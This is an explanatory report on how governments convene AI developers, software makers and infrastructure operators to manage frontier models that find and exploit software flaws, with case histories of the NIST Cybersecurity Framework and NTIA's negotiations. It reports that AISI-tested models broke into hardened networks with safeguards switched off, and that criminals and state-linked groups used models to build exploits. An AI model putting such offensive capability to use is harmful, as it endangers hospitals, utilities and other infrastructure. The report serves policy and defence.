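# Government-convened best practices for deploying AI models with advanced cyber capabilities

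## Why the release of cyber-capable AI models takes coordination

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can find flaws in software, or write code that exploits them, well enough to matter to people who attack or defend computer networks. Most of these cyber-capable models are general-purpose systems that also draft letters and write programs. The strongest general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. The company that builds such a model decides who may use it, but the decision also affects banks, hospitals, water utilities and government offices whose software contains flaws that the model can find.

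Governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have tried to close that gap by convening AI developers and companies from other sectors to share information or agree on conduct, without a law that dictates the result. These meetings may produce a voluntary framework, which is a written set of practices that is not legally binding, or they may produce nothing further. Much of the concern is for critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, banking, health care and communications.

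### From discovery to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is the repair. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in the program a hospital's staff use to log in from home. By custom, she follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means she tells the program's maker privately and gives it time to make a repair, normally 90 days, before publishing. The maker's engineers confirm the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The hospital stays exposed until it installs that patch. Installation can involve a trial on a spare system, backups, a plan for undoing the change, approvals and a night when the service can go down.

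Attackers have less to do than defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of how to release such models, describes the attacker's steps as finding the flaw, building an exploit and striking. Attackers don't have to worry about whether the exploit breaks something else, or wait for thousands of customers to act. A published patch also saves them work by showing where the flaw was. According to SC Media's column *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, security researchers in May 2026 used an AI coding tool to turn a new patch for Drupal, software that runs many websites, into a working exploit in 51 minutes, with one human intervention. The column estimates that an expert without AI would need at least a couple of days.

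Installing a patch can take far longer than that. Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control* gives Microsoft's own median times as about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers. Network appliances, which route and filter traffic, can go unpatched for over a year. But the security company Rapid7 found that attackers used serious flaws an average of three days after publication, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

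The three-day figure describes flaws that attackers used, of which Rapid7 tracked 43 in the third quarter of 2026. Attackers ignore most other flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about 95,000 vulnerabilities had received a public catalogue number (a CVE) in 2026 by November, while the US government had added 217 to its list of those known to be in use. The security firm VulnCheck counts 1,363 out of 100,000, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Both counts put the share below 2 per cent, but it is hard for defenders to identify those flaws before attackers do.

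### The same search for attackers and defenders

Defenders looking for flaws to repair and attackers looking for flaws to exploit carry out the same technical search, so a model that finds flaws quickly speeds up the first step for both. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, made this point to the US Congress in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) recommended that defenders use models to search their own systems for flaws before others do, and reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents in their operations. At the same hearing, a Google executive described criminals who had used a model to help find an unknown flaw and build an exploit for a mass attack (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Google alerted the software's maker, and the flaw was patched in time.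 It was then the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had seen.

AI models' cyber capabilities advanced considerably between April and December 2026. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could get through a small and weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI published results from its hardest simulated network so far. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured company network in every completed run, although the testers had planted no way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

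The test conditions favoured the models in some respects. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. AI has done less in recorded attacks than in the laboratory. Only 8 per cent of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked involved AI in an operational role, and people still chose the targets.

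### Why faster discovery creates a backlog

The increase in discovery is already adding to defenders' work. Microsoft repaired 1,093 flaws in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security. The volunteers and company engineers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, used to receive two or three security reports a week. By March 2026 they were receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, according to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), a comment by one of the people who handle the reports.

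Suppose a software maker learns of 10 genuine flaws a week and can repair 12, so it has no backlog. A cyber-capable model then triples discovery to 30 a week. If the repair team's output stays the same, the backlog grows by 18 flaws a week and reaches 180 after ten weeks. A flaw found at that point waits 15 weeks for repair. If AI also doubles the team's output to 24 a week, the backlog still grows, but by only 6 a week. In either case, customers take another four weeks to install each patch.

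| After ten weeks | Team repairs 12 a week | Team repairs 24 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 300 | 300 |
| Patches finished | 120 | 240 |
| Patches finished and installed | 72 | 144 |
| Flaws waiting for a patch | 180 | 60 |

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) puts this in general form. If *a* genuine, actionable flaws arrive per week and the team can repair *μ*, the backlog is stable in the long run only if *a* < *μ*. Above that, it grows by *a* − *μ* each week. The speed-up in discovery that a team can absorb is its repair capacity divided by the old arrival rate. In the example, that is 12/10, or 1.2, so a model that made discovery 30 per cent faster would make the backlog grow. Faghani adds that an overloaded team also sorts flaws less well, so dangerous ones wait behind trivial ones.

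The flood of flaws would only partly end once the old ones have all been found. Faghani separates a temporary shock, while AI works through the stock of old flaws, from a permanent flow of flaws that comes with new code and new configurations. The size of the permanent flow is an empirical question, and the parameters in Faghani's model do not come from measurements of real organisations.

Not every report describes a real flaw, either. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes candidate reports, which are suspicions, from accepted vulnerabilities, which the software's maintainers have confirmed, and both from exploits that work against a real target. AI makes candidate reports very easy to produce, but people still have to confirm them, review the patches and fit them into a release. In open-source projects, those people are often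 short of time and money. Defenders can still need to find more flaws, however. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks, so a defender who strengthens only patching can still lose to attackers who find flaws first.

Patching faster can itself cause failures. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, but emergency patches often go into core systems without the full round of tests, as a security executive told CNA after a series of large outages in November 2026. A bank therefore has to weigh the risk of an intrusion if it delays a patch against the risk of an outage if it rushes. Early warning is valuable because it leaves time for testing.

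### Why the order of access matters

In the earlier example, the software maker has 300 findable flaws. If attackers get the model on the same day as the maker, all 300 are open when they begin to look. If attackers get it ten weeks later, customers have closed 72 of them, or 144 with the faster repair team. The head start helps only to the extent that people complete and install repairs during it.

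Landolt and colleagues reach the same view more formally, using a game in which an AI developer first chooses when each side receives a new model. A defender and an attacker then race over a set of flaws, one step per round, and each step's probability of success depends on the model in hand. An exploit does less damage as more customers install the patch. The gap between the two sides' models protects the defender. If both sides get a better model at once, the attacker still has the shorter path, and the defender can even end up worse off. Early access for the defender alone helps. The success rates come from a panel of language models that stood in for human experts, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular number of weeks of early access.

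Such a gap may not last long, because other people are searching for flaws too. The security company AISLE reported a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on 6 January 2026, and a researcher at Anthropic independently reported the same one 63 days later. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models from below the frontier, with four attempts each, together found 84 of 95 flaws that AI had previously discovered. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) suggests that they would do less well in an open search. In that study, the strongest model found 116 distinct flaws, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each.

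Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards after release. Haigh, citing AISI, puts such models four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to match the December results during 2027. A study by the rating agency Moody's, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, found that half of the vulnerabilities attackers were known to be using were still unpatched 87 days after disclosure. Restricting a model can therefore give defenders roughly one or two periods of that length to patch, provided they use them.

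### Who holds what

AI developers choose who gets access to their models first, set the safeguards and can close accounts. But they generally cannot repair another company's product, and they do not know which hospitals run an old version of it.

Infrastructure operators depend on software makers for patches, but the makers cannot make them install those patches, and many operators have old equipment and few specialists. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that the security firm Detectify found its public-sector customers fixed 8.3 per cent of serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 30.6 per cent in finance and 46.2 per cent among consumer brands. These are one firm's customers, so the figures may not hold for whole sectors. Detectify's chief executive attributes the public sector's delays to systems owned by other departments, replacements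 that need a procurement process, and services that cannot stop.

Governments have legal powers and intelligence about who is attacking whom that companies lack. They can arrange secret tests of a model before its release, as the United States set out to do with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. But private companies build the models and write most of the software, and governments cannot patch the software in a privately owned power station. A developer that holds back its model on its own gains a few months but leaves the software flaws unfixed.

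The parties need each other, but they may not need a government to bring them together. Meserole asks for official guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on whether information they give to an agency could become public. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, considers the antitrust worry a myth, since US authorities have said for two decades that genuine exchanges about cyber threats are lawful. It would leave coordination to developers, software makers and operators, who have their own reasons to protect their networks. This argument is strongest for large companies with security teams. A small water utility has the same interest in safety, but may have no staff to take part and no way to use a frontier model if it got one.

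### Four forms of convening, and how to compare them

Officials can bring these parties together in several ways. A **private briefing** is a closed meeting in which officials and selected companies share what they know. It is quick and can cover secret information, but it leaves outsiders little to check. In the **open negotiation of a text**, also called a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society groups, researchers and agencies revise a draft until most of them can accept it. This takes months or years, but anyone can read the result.

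A **signed pledge** is a list of promises signed by particular companies or states, though a few people may have drafted it in private. A **standing body** has members and a routine, and continues after the first meeting. The usual example is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange information on cyber threats. These forms are often combined. A briefing can prepare for a pledge, and a negotiated text needs someone to keep it up to date.

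Since the results differ so much in kind, a fair comparison puts the same questions to each:

- Who was in the room? A rule for installing patches that no operator helped to write may be impossible to follow.
- What did the meeting produce: a text, a promise, a channel for information, or early access to a model?
- Did anyone check compliance, and could that person see more than the companies chose to publish?
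- What changed in the way companies released models, repaired software or installed patches?

The last of these is the hardest to answer, and measuring activity does not answer it. The US government ran an automated scheme under a 2015 law for exchanging technical signs of attacks. The volume of shared material rose in 2024, but the Internet Governance Project points out that the number of participants had fallen by 65 per cent since 2020, to 18 federal bodies and 87 others. It also notes that a single private platform supplied 89 per cent of the public collection. Even a real improvement can have another cause. If a software maker repairs flaws faster in the year after it signs a pledge, the reason may be that its customers demanded it or that AI tools got better.

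## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, 2013 to 2024

The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary text that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with industry in 2013, long before AI models could find software flaws in large numbers. It sets out what an organisation should be able to do to protect its computer systems and lets the organisation choose how. Companies and governments in many countries adopted it. It is much less clear whether it made them safer, although government auditors have been examining the question since 2015.

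### An executive order in place of a law

Congress had tried and failed to pass new cybersecurity legislation. Its last major cybersecurity law was from 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order*, and dealt with the federal government's own systems. Private companies owned most of the country's critical infrastructure, and a president acting alone has little power to impose new legal duties on them. Executive Order 13636, which President Barack Obama issued in February 2013, therefore relied on their cooperation.

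The order put NIST in charge of writing a framework. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate anyone, which NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* gives as one reason for the choice. *Executive Order 13636* (2013), published in the Federal Register, required NIST to draw on standards that industry already used, favour no particular technology and open its work to public comment. NIST had 240 days to produce a preliminary version and a year to produce the final one. The framework also had to include "guidance for measuring the performance" of organisations that used it.

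Other parts of the order aimed to get companies to use the framework. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would run a voluntary programme to support adoption and coordinate incentives. Defence and procurement officials would advise on writing security standards into government contracts. Infrastructure regulators would review whether their rules were strong enough and whether they had the legal authority to base requirements on the framework. But the order gave no agency new power to regulate, so any obligation would have to come through contracts or other laws.

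### A year of drafting

Two weeks after the order, before drafting the framework, NIST published a request for information that asked companies which standards they used and how well these worked. NIST counted more than 270 responses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 246 unique ones.

Five workshops followed. The first, in April, was an online broadcast from Washington that explained the process. In May, at a three-day meeting in Pittsburgh, participants told NIST what was working, where they wanted more guidance and which topics to leave out. NIST published an outline on 1 July, and participants at the San Diego workshop discussed what the categories should contain. NIST released a full draft on 28 August. At the September workshop near Dallas, small groups reviewed the draft and asked NIST, among other things, to express its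 main part as outcomes that an organisation should achieve. NIST released a revised version for formal comment on 29 October and held the last workshop in Raleigh in November, with separate sessions for small and medium-sized businesses.

The formal round brought in 202 submissions with nearly 2,500 separate comments, all of which NIST posted publicly. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) explains that the agency dropped its separate method for protecting privacy because many commenters thought it did not reflect what companies generally did, and replaced it with an alternative that participants had proposed. Many commenters also wanted the document to stress throughout that it was voluntary. Commenters disagreed about what it meant to "adopt" the framework, so later attempts to count adopters had no settled definition to use.

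Version 1.0 appeared on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order. NIST counted over 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments across the whole process. When GAO surveyed participants, 186 of 251 respondents were satisfied with their opportunities to give feedback and only 8 were dissatisfied. But the response rate was 12 per cent, and GAO had sent the questionnaire only to people who had registered for a workshop or answered a request for information, so the results exclude operators that had no staff to spare for either.

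### Outcomes, tiers and profiles

The main part of the framework, the core, is a nested list. Version 1.1, which GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) describes in detail, has five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These are divided into 23 categories, such as asset management, and then into 108 subcategories, each with a more specific outcome. One outcome under "detect" is that staff analyse suspicious events to understand the attacker's targets and methods. References beside the outcomes list existing standards that show a way to achieve them. The 2024 version added a sixth function, "govern", which covers management's responsibilities.

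An organisation uses this list to write a profile, which records the outcomes it achieves now and those it wants to achieve. It can also place itself in one of four tiers according to how it manages risk. An organisation in the lowest tier, "partial", reacts informally as problems arise. The other tiers are "risk informed", "repeatable" and "adaptive".

Suppose a water utility serves a town of 30,000 people and employs one computer technician. The controllers that run its pumps are 15 years old. A short profile for the utility could use six of the 22 categories in the 2024 version of the NIST framework.

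| Function and category | Current state | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: roles and responsibilities | Nobody is formally in charge of cybersecurity | The operations manager answers for it to the board |
| Identify: asset management | The technician keeps a list of office computers | The list also covers every pump controller and remote connection |
| Protect: access control | Operators share one password for remote access | Each operator has a separate login |
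| Protect: platform security | The technician installs patches when there is time | Staff patch on a schedule and isolate controllers that they cannot patch |
| Detect: continuous monitoring | Nobody looks at the network records | A contractor reviews alerts every day |
| Recover: recovery plan | Backups exist, but nobody has tried them | Staff practise restoring the control system once a year |

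The differences between the last two columns are the utility's to-do list. If it has money for two items this year, it might start with the shared password, since anyone who obtains it can reach the pumps from outside, and the inventory, since staff cannot protect controllers they have forgotten about. For now, the utility would probably place itself in the lowest tier.

A bank could fill in the same six rows quite differently. Under platform security, it might patch thousands of computers automatically overnight, while the utility disconnects an old controller from the internet because its maker no longer issues patches. Both measures can meet the outcome. If NIST had prescribed automatic patching, the utility could not have complied, and rules about pump controllers would have been useless to the bank. NIST writes in its summary of the 2024 version that the framework "does not prescribe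 how outcomes should be achieved".

Profiles are hard to compare, however, because the utility sets its own target and the framework does not limit how long a patch may wait. An organisation that patches in two days and one that takes two months can both report that they maintain their software in line with the risk.

### What is known about adoption

FedScoop's *Tech firms, associations lead response to cybersecurity framework* reported doubts about uptake in 2014, the framework's first year, along with a reply from NIST's Adam Sedgewick that counting adopters missed the point. Dark Reading's *5 Years of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that more than 30 per cent of US organisations used the framework in 2015. By October 2021, it had been translated into seven languages and NIST had counted about 1.6 million downloads, though some people who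 downloaded it may never have used it.

Better evidence might have come from the federal agencies with a lead role in particular sectors, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water and the Treasury for finance, but their own knowledge of the framework's use grew slowly. Nine lead agencies cover the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reported that 12 of the 16 sectors had guidance on using the framework, but that no lead agency had measured its use. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) included interviews with 12 organisations, all of which used the framework at least in part and reported some benefit.

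| GAO review | Could agencies say how far organisations had adopted the framework? | Could they say whether security had improved? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No agency had measured it | Outside the review's scope |
| 2020 | Two of nine agencies had a method, and two more had begun work on one | No agency had reported sector-wide improvements |
| 2022 | Yes for 3 of 16 sectors, first steps in 4, nothing in 9 | Yes for 2 of 16 sectors, first steps in 3, nothing in 11 |

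Even a "yes" in 2022 could rest on less than a survey of the whole sector. For defence suppliers, it meant that about 95 per cent of the relevant contracts contained a security clause. For government facilities, it meant that federal agencies had filed required reports. For water, the EPA knew that 146 of the 264 utilities eligible for its voluntary assessments had adopted the framework.

Surveys in other sectors found fairly high use of the framework among those who answered. The Department of Energy sent a poll to 145 experts at 77 companies. Of those who replied, 71 per cent said they had implemented the framework, most of them together with the department's own model. In a survey of small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 of 100 used it. Hospitals that responded to a survey published in 2023 had implemented 70.7 per cent of it. The Department of Agriculture wrote to about 350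 representatives of the food sector but received too few answers to use. Organisations that don't reply may well differ from those that do, so these figures probably overstate use across the sectors as a whole.

GAO heard that some organisations did not adopt the framework because they lacked money or people with the right skills. Others had more pressing work or already had to follow different rules. An EPA official said that many water utilities in 2022 had not made cybersecurity part of daily operations and did not know that NIST's tools existed, which is close to the invented example above.

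### What is known about its effect

Adoption of the framework does not show that it improved security. A utility can write a profile and never act on it, or replace a shared password because its insurer required it rather than because of the framework.

The most detailed figures on improvement come from the EPA. The 146 water utilities reported carrying out 38 per cent of the framework's activities at their first assessment and 50 per cent after two follow-ups. GAO calls this an increase of about 32 per cent, which is correct relative to the starting level, but the gain was 12 percentage points and the utilities were still not carrying out half of the activities. They had volunteered and had received technical help along the way. Without a similar group that received neither the framework nor the help, it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the framework.

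The Defense Department later found that related security practices had improved by an average of 42 per cent among suppliers that had gone through its assessment more than once. DHS came closer to measuring exposure to attack. Among organisations that used its vulnerability-scanning service, the average number of flaws that attackers were known to be using fell between April 2022 and June 2023. But the scanning may have contributed more to that fall than the framework did, because it is designed to find such flaws. None of these figures measures how many break-ins the framework prevented.

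The lead agencies said that causes were hard to separate. Energy officials gave GAO the example of an organisation that installs a security tool in line with the framework. If the tool then stopped an attack, the organisation would not know whether to credit the framework or the tool. A more common complaint, from eight of the nine agencies, was that they could not get useful information because providing it was voluntary.

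Progress since then has been smaller than the number of implemented recommendations suggests. In 2020, GAO made nine recommendations to lead agencies on measuring improvement, and it has marked seven as implemented. One of the seven was to the Department of Agriculture, which concluded in January 2025 that the extent of improvement in the food sector was unknown because organisations had little information and were unwilling to share it. The other two, to the Treasury and the Department of Energy, remain open. In April 2026, the Department of Energy told GAO that it relied on indirect signs such as voluntary self-assessments, but by June it had not supplied documents to support this.

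### From voluntary text to requirement

The framework became mandatory for federal agencies in May 2017, when Executive Order 13800 required their heads to use it and to report within 90 days on how they managed their risks. A year later, officials had assessed 96 agencies and judged 71 at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not implemented elements of the framework. Mandatory reporting did not make the agencies secure, but it gave officials a count of those at risk, which they lacked for sectors where the framework remained voluntary.

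Defence suppliers came under a less direct obligation, through their contracts. NIST Special Publication 800-171 sets separate, more detailed security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Defense Department's purchasing rules require contractors to meet those requirements, which the department has matched to the framework's functions.

The department's inspector general found in July 2019 that officials did not consistently track whether contractors were meeting the requirements in their contracts. The department later developed a certification programme that includes verifying a company's safeguards as a condition of winning a contract.

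Regulators and insurers also influenced whether firms adopted the framework. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms concentrate on what their regulators require and were unlikely to implement the framework unless regulators demanded it. The industry's coordinating council therefore wrote a version that matches the five functions to existing financial rules, and asked regulators to recognise it. Dark Reading reported that insurers had "all but required" clients to follow the framework as a condition of cover.

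The government did not always use the framework when it wanted to compel companies to act. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on the Colonial pipeline led to fuel shortages in part of the United States. The Transportation Security Administration responded with directives that required operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, test their defences and prepare contingency plans. These duties were specific and covered a small group of companies, whereas the framework listed 108 outcomes for organisations of all kinds.

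### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

In January 2014, NIST expected to act as convener only until an organisation outside government could take over the framework. Congress instead passed an act that December that gave NIST a permanent role in maintaining the text, while keeping the framework voluntary and led by industry. NIST released version 1.1 in April 2018, after two more workshops and two rounds of comments. The new version covered identity checks and risks from suppliers more fully.

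Work on version 2.0 began with another request for information in 2022, which drew 134 comments. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Cybersecurity RFI* (2022) grouped the commenters' recommendations into themes as a starting point for the update. Users valued the framework's flexible, simple and voluntary design and wanted to keep it.

NIST released version 2.0 in February 2024 and said the framework was now explicitly for all organisations, not only those in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2024). The new "govern" function brings together risk strategy, policy, oversight, the division of responsibilities and supplier management. These are decisions for senior managers, who control the budget that a lone technician needs. The emphasis on suppliers also suits an operator that depends on other companies for its patches.

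NIST has left much of the detail to profiles for particular industries, such as a draft for semiconductor manufacturers that it opened to comment in early 2025. The key practices of October 2026 also build on the framework. Six years passed between versions 1.1 and 2.0, a long time given how quickly AI models' cyber capabilities advanced in 2026. Broad outcomes stay current longer than technical instructions, but they give less help with a new threat.

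### The dispute over measurement

GAO's main criticism is that, without better data, no one can tell how far the framework has improved protection. The 2013 order called for guidance on measuring performance, and in 2015 GAO accepted that the tiers met this legal requirement because organisations could use them to track their own progress. But organisations choose their own tiers, so the tiers are of little use to an outsider comparing hospitals. NIST introduced measurement methods in a January 2017 draft of version 1.1, according to its *Framework Development Archive*, and opened a measurement programme in 2020. Energy officials who looked at the programme told GAO that its tools helped organisations manage their own risks but did not measure use of the framework.

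The framework's supporters reply that companies adopted it because it was flexible. The 2013 comments lend this some support, since companies that wanted the word "voluntary" throughout the text are unlikely to have welcomed a duty to report results. Users' praise for the design in 2022 is weaker evidence, because organisations that had found it unhelpful had less reason to comment. Even if flexibility did lead companies to adopt the framework, that does not show whether the framework reduced the number of successful attacks.

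Voluntary participation does not rule out measurement, however. Where agencies could not compel organisations to report, they seem to have learned most when they offered a useful service in return. The EPA offered water utilities an assessment and an action plan, and learned about their progress while helping them. DHS got its figures from organisations that wanted their networks scanned. The Department of Agriculture mainly sent out questions, and received no answers from private companies about their plans to implement the framework.

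## The US Commerce Department's open negotiations, 2012 to 2021

NIST asked companies what they wanted in the Cybersecurity Framework and then wrote the text itself. From 2012, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, held open meetings and let whoever attended draft the text. It used this method first for consumer privacy and later for software security. Nine consumer and privacy groups walked out of its talks on facial recognition. Its later talks on listing software components contributed to an executive order and the rules for medical devices.

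### Who could join and who decided

In a February 2012 plan, the White House told NTIA to bring together companies, consumer groups and others to write privacy codes. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct* (2012) set the terms. Any person or organisation could join, even after talks had begun. If participants disagreed, NTIA would help them clarify their positions and look for a compromise, "rather than substituting its own judgment". A finished code would bind only the companies that publicly committed to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could then treat a broken commitment as deception.

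The notice said that "consensus" had no single definition and asked the public for suggestions. The first process, on how mobile apps tell users what data they collect, began in July 2012 without a settled rule. Participants voted on their own procedures, and John Verdi, the NTIA official who facilitated the meetings, grouped the results. In *The Privacy Multistakeholder Process Turns to Substance* (2012), he called these groupings rough and "certainly not binding".

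A year later, 39 of 40 participants voted to start testing the code. Carson's *Did NTIA's Multi-Stakeholder Process Work?* quotes Verdi's explanation that consensus did not mean unanimity and that no single person could stop the group. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, replied that there was no consensus and the code was unfinished. A representative of app developers complained that people were voting on things they did not know about. NTIA published only 19 of the code's 142 earlier versions, according to Carson's *With U.S. Politically Divided, Multi-Stakeholder Processes Are the Future*.

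The rule for approving documents was no clearer in a later NTIA process on security updates for internet-connected devices. The Internet Governance Project attended a meeting where a document seemed to pass because nobody in the almost silent room objected. The group recommended that NTIA borrow written decision rules from established internet bodies.

### Facial recognition, 2014 to 2016

In December 2013, NTIA announced talks on a voluntary but enforceable code for companies that use facial recognition. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* lists 11 meetings between February 2014 and 11 June 2015. Before the last meeting, participants had not yet settled two basic questions, according to Next TV's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions*. One was whether to exempt companies that use the technology to prevent fraud and theft. The other was whether companies should need a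 person's permission first for all other uses or could go ahead until the person objected.

After 16 months of negotiations, nine groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Consumer Federation of America, left on 16 June. They had failed to get agreement even on the minimum that EFF's *Privacy Advocates' Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015) describes, which is that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they have never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name.

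An industry group answered that consensus was still possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing, according to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). But control over sharing applies to data a company already holds, and the privacy groups wanted people to have a choice before a company identified them.

The two sides may have been closer than the talks suggested. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar who took part, said that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it. He complained in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the trade associations took a less protective position than the companies they represented. State laws requiring consent in Illinois and Texas covered one in eight Americans, according to The Intercept (2015). The privacy groups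 therefore had little reason to endorse a weaker national text and could seek similar laws in other states.

The remaining participants met three more times and in June 2016 finished a three-page set of best practices, instead of the enforceable code that NTIA had announced. The National Law Review reported that its recommendations include disclosing how companies collect, store and use facial data. Trade associations welcomed the document, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said that it offered "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

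There is little evidence that anyone used the text. NTIA's record includes statements from supporters and critics but lists no company that adopted it. The mobile app code got more use, at least at first. Within about a year of the vote, the software company Intuit was testing a notice based on it, and the security company Lookout had released a free tool that let other developers make their own.

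### Vulnerability disclosure, 2015 to 2016

NTIA turned to security in 2015, starting with how outside researchers report software flaws and how companies respond. International standards for coordinated disclosure already existed, but many companies did not follow them, and some threatened researchers with legal action. NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) describes four in-person meetings over more than a year and the three working groups that did most of the work.

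One group ran two surveys, and another wrote a template policy for industries in which a software flaw can injure people. The last group worked with an international association of incident response teams on flaws that affect many companies at once, such as those in a shared open-source library. Its draft guidelines also cover what to do when a flaw becomes public before some affected companies are ready, a problem that the 2026 clearinghouse for AI-found flaws also faces.

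The surveys drew answers from 414 researchers in 51 countries and 285 companies that make or run technology. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports these results for the researchers:

| Researchers who... | Share |
|---|---|
| generally coordinated disclosure in some form | 92% |
| expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the flaw | 95% |
| received such a notice | 58% |
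| had gone public because a deadline for a response passed | more than 25% |
| named possible legal action as a reason to hesitate | 60% |
| expected payment | 15% |

Most of these researchers wanted a response from companies more than they wanted money. Of those who expected a timeline for a repair, only 18 per cent thought companies should keep to it whatever the circumstances. A company could therefore keep some researchers from publishing early by replying to them and explaining any delay.

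The working group divided companies into "more mature" and "less mature" according to their practices. Among the more mature, 76 per cent had reviewed their own handling of flaws, but only about 40 per cent had looked at the international standards. Fewer than 20 per cent of the less mature had done either. A third of all companies considered whether their suppliers had a procedure for handling flaws.

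These figures probably overstate how well disclosure worked. The group found respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that people with experience of disclosure were more likely to answer. It also cited an estimate by HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes, that 94 per cent of the 2,000 large companies on a Forbes list had no established channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Open-source developers objected that the questions suited commercial companies, so the survey offers little evidence about the volunteers who now receive many AI-generated reports.

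The voluntary template was meant to help a company write its first disclosure policy. It covers questions such as which products to include and how the policy might expand. A maker of infusion pumps, for example, could start with its current model and add older ones once it had enough staff to answer reports. The survey report recommended that policies protect researchers from legal action, which 60 per cent of them had said they feared. Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016), a post by a participant, expressed the hope that knowing the current state of practice would make later efforts more effective, though measuring progress would require repeating the survey.

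### The software bill of materials, 2018 to 2021

Most programs contain components that other people wrote. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists those components. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in an encryption library, and a hospital owns 400 networked devices from five makers. If the hospital has SBOMs for the devices, staff can search them for the library's name and version instead of asking every maker which devices contain it. They might find the library in 60 infusion pumps, which they can then isolate until a patch arrives. The SBOMs may not show whether the pumps actually use the faulty part of the library.

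NTIA opened talks on lists of software components in July 2018. *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018) said the agency would judge success by how widely organisations adopted the findings, a harder test than agreement on a text. Participants set up a trial in health care, led by one person from a New York hospital and one from the device maker Siemens Healthineers. Five device makers and three health care providers took part, according to the Linux Foundation's *Healthcare industry proof of concept successfully uses SPDX* (2020).

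NTIA's *Software Component Transparency* (2019) reports that the makers in the trial produced lists, in two existing formats, for devices that the hospitals already owned. The hospitals downloaded the lists from a shared folder and loaded them into their equipment databases and scanning tools. They could then identify devices with known flaws and check their inventory as new flaws emerged. They still had to work out by hand which components their makers no longer supported, and they did not test whether their records would stay accurate when a device's software changed. The participants reported the results themselves through questionnaires. The trial therefore shows that a few willing organisations could exchange and use the lists, but it does not show that the lists made hospitals safer.

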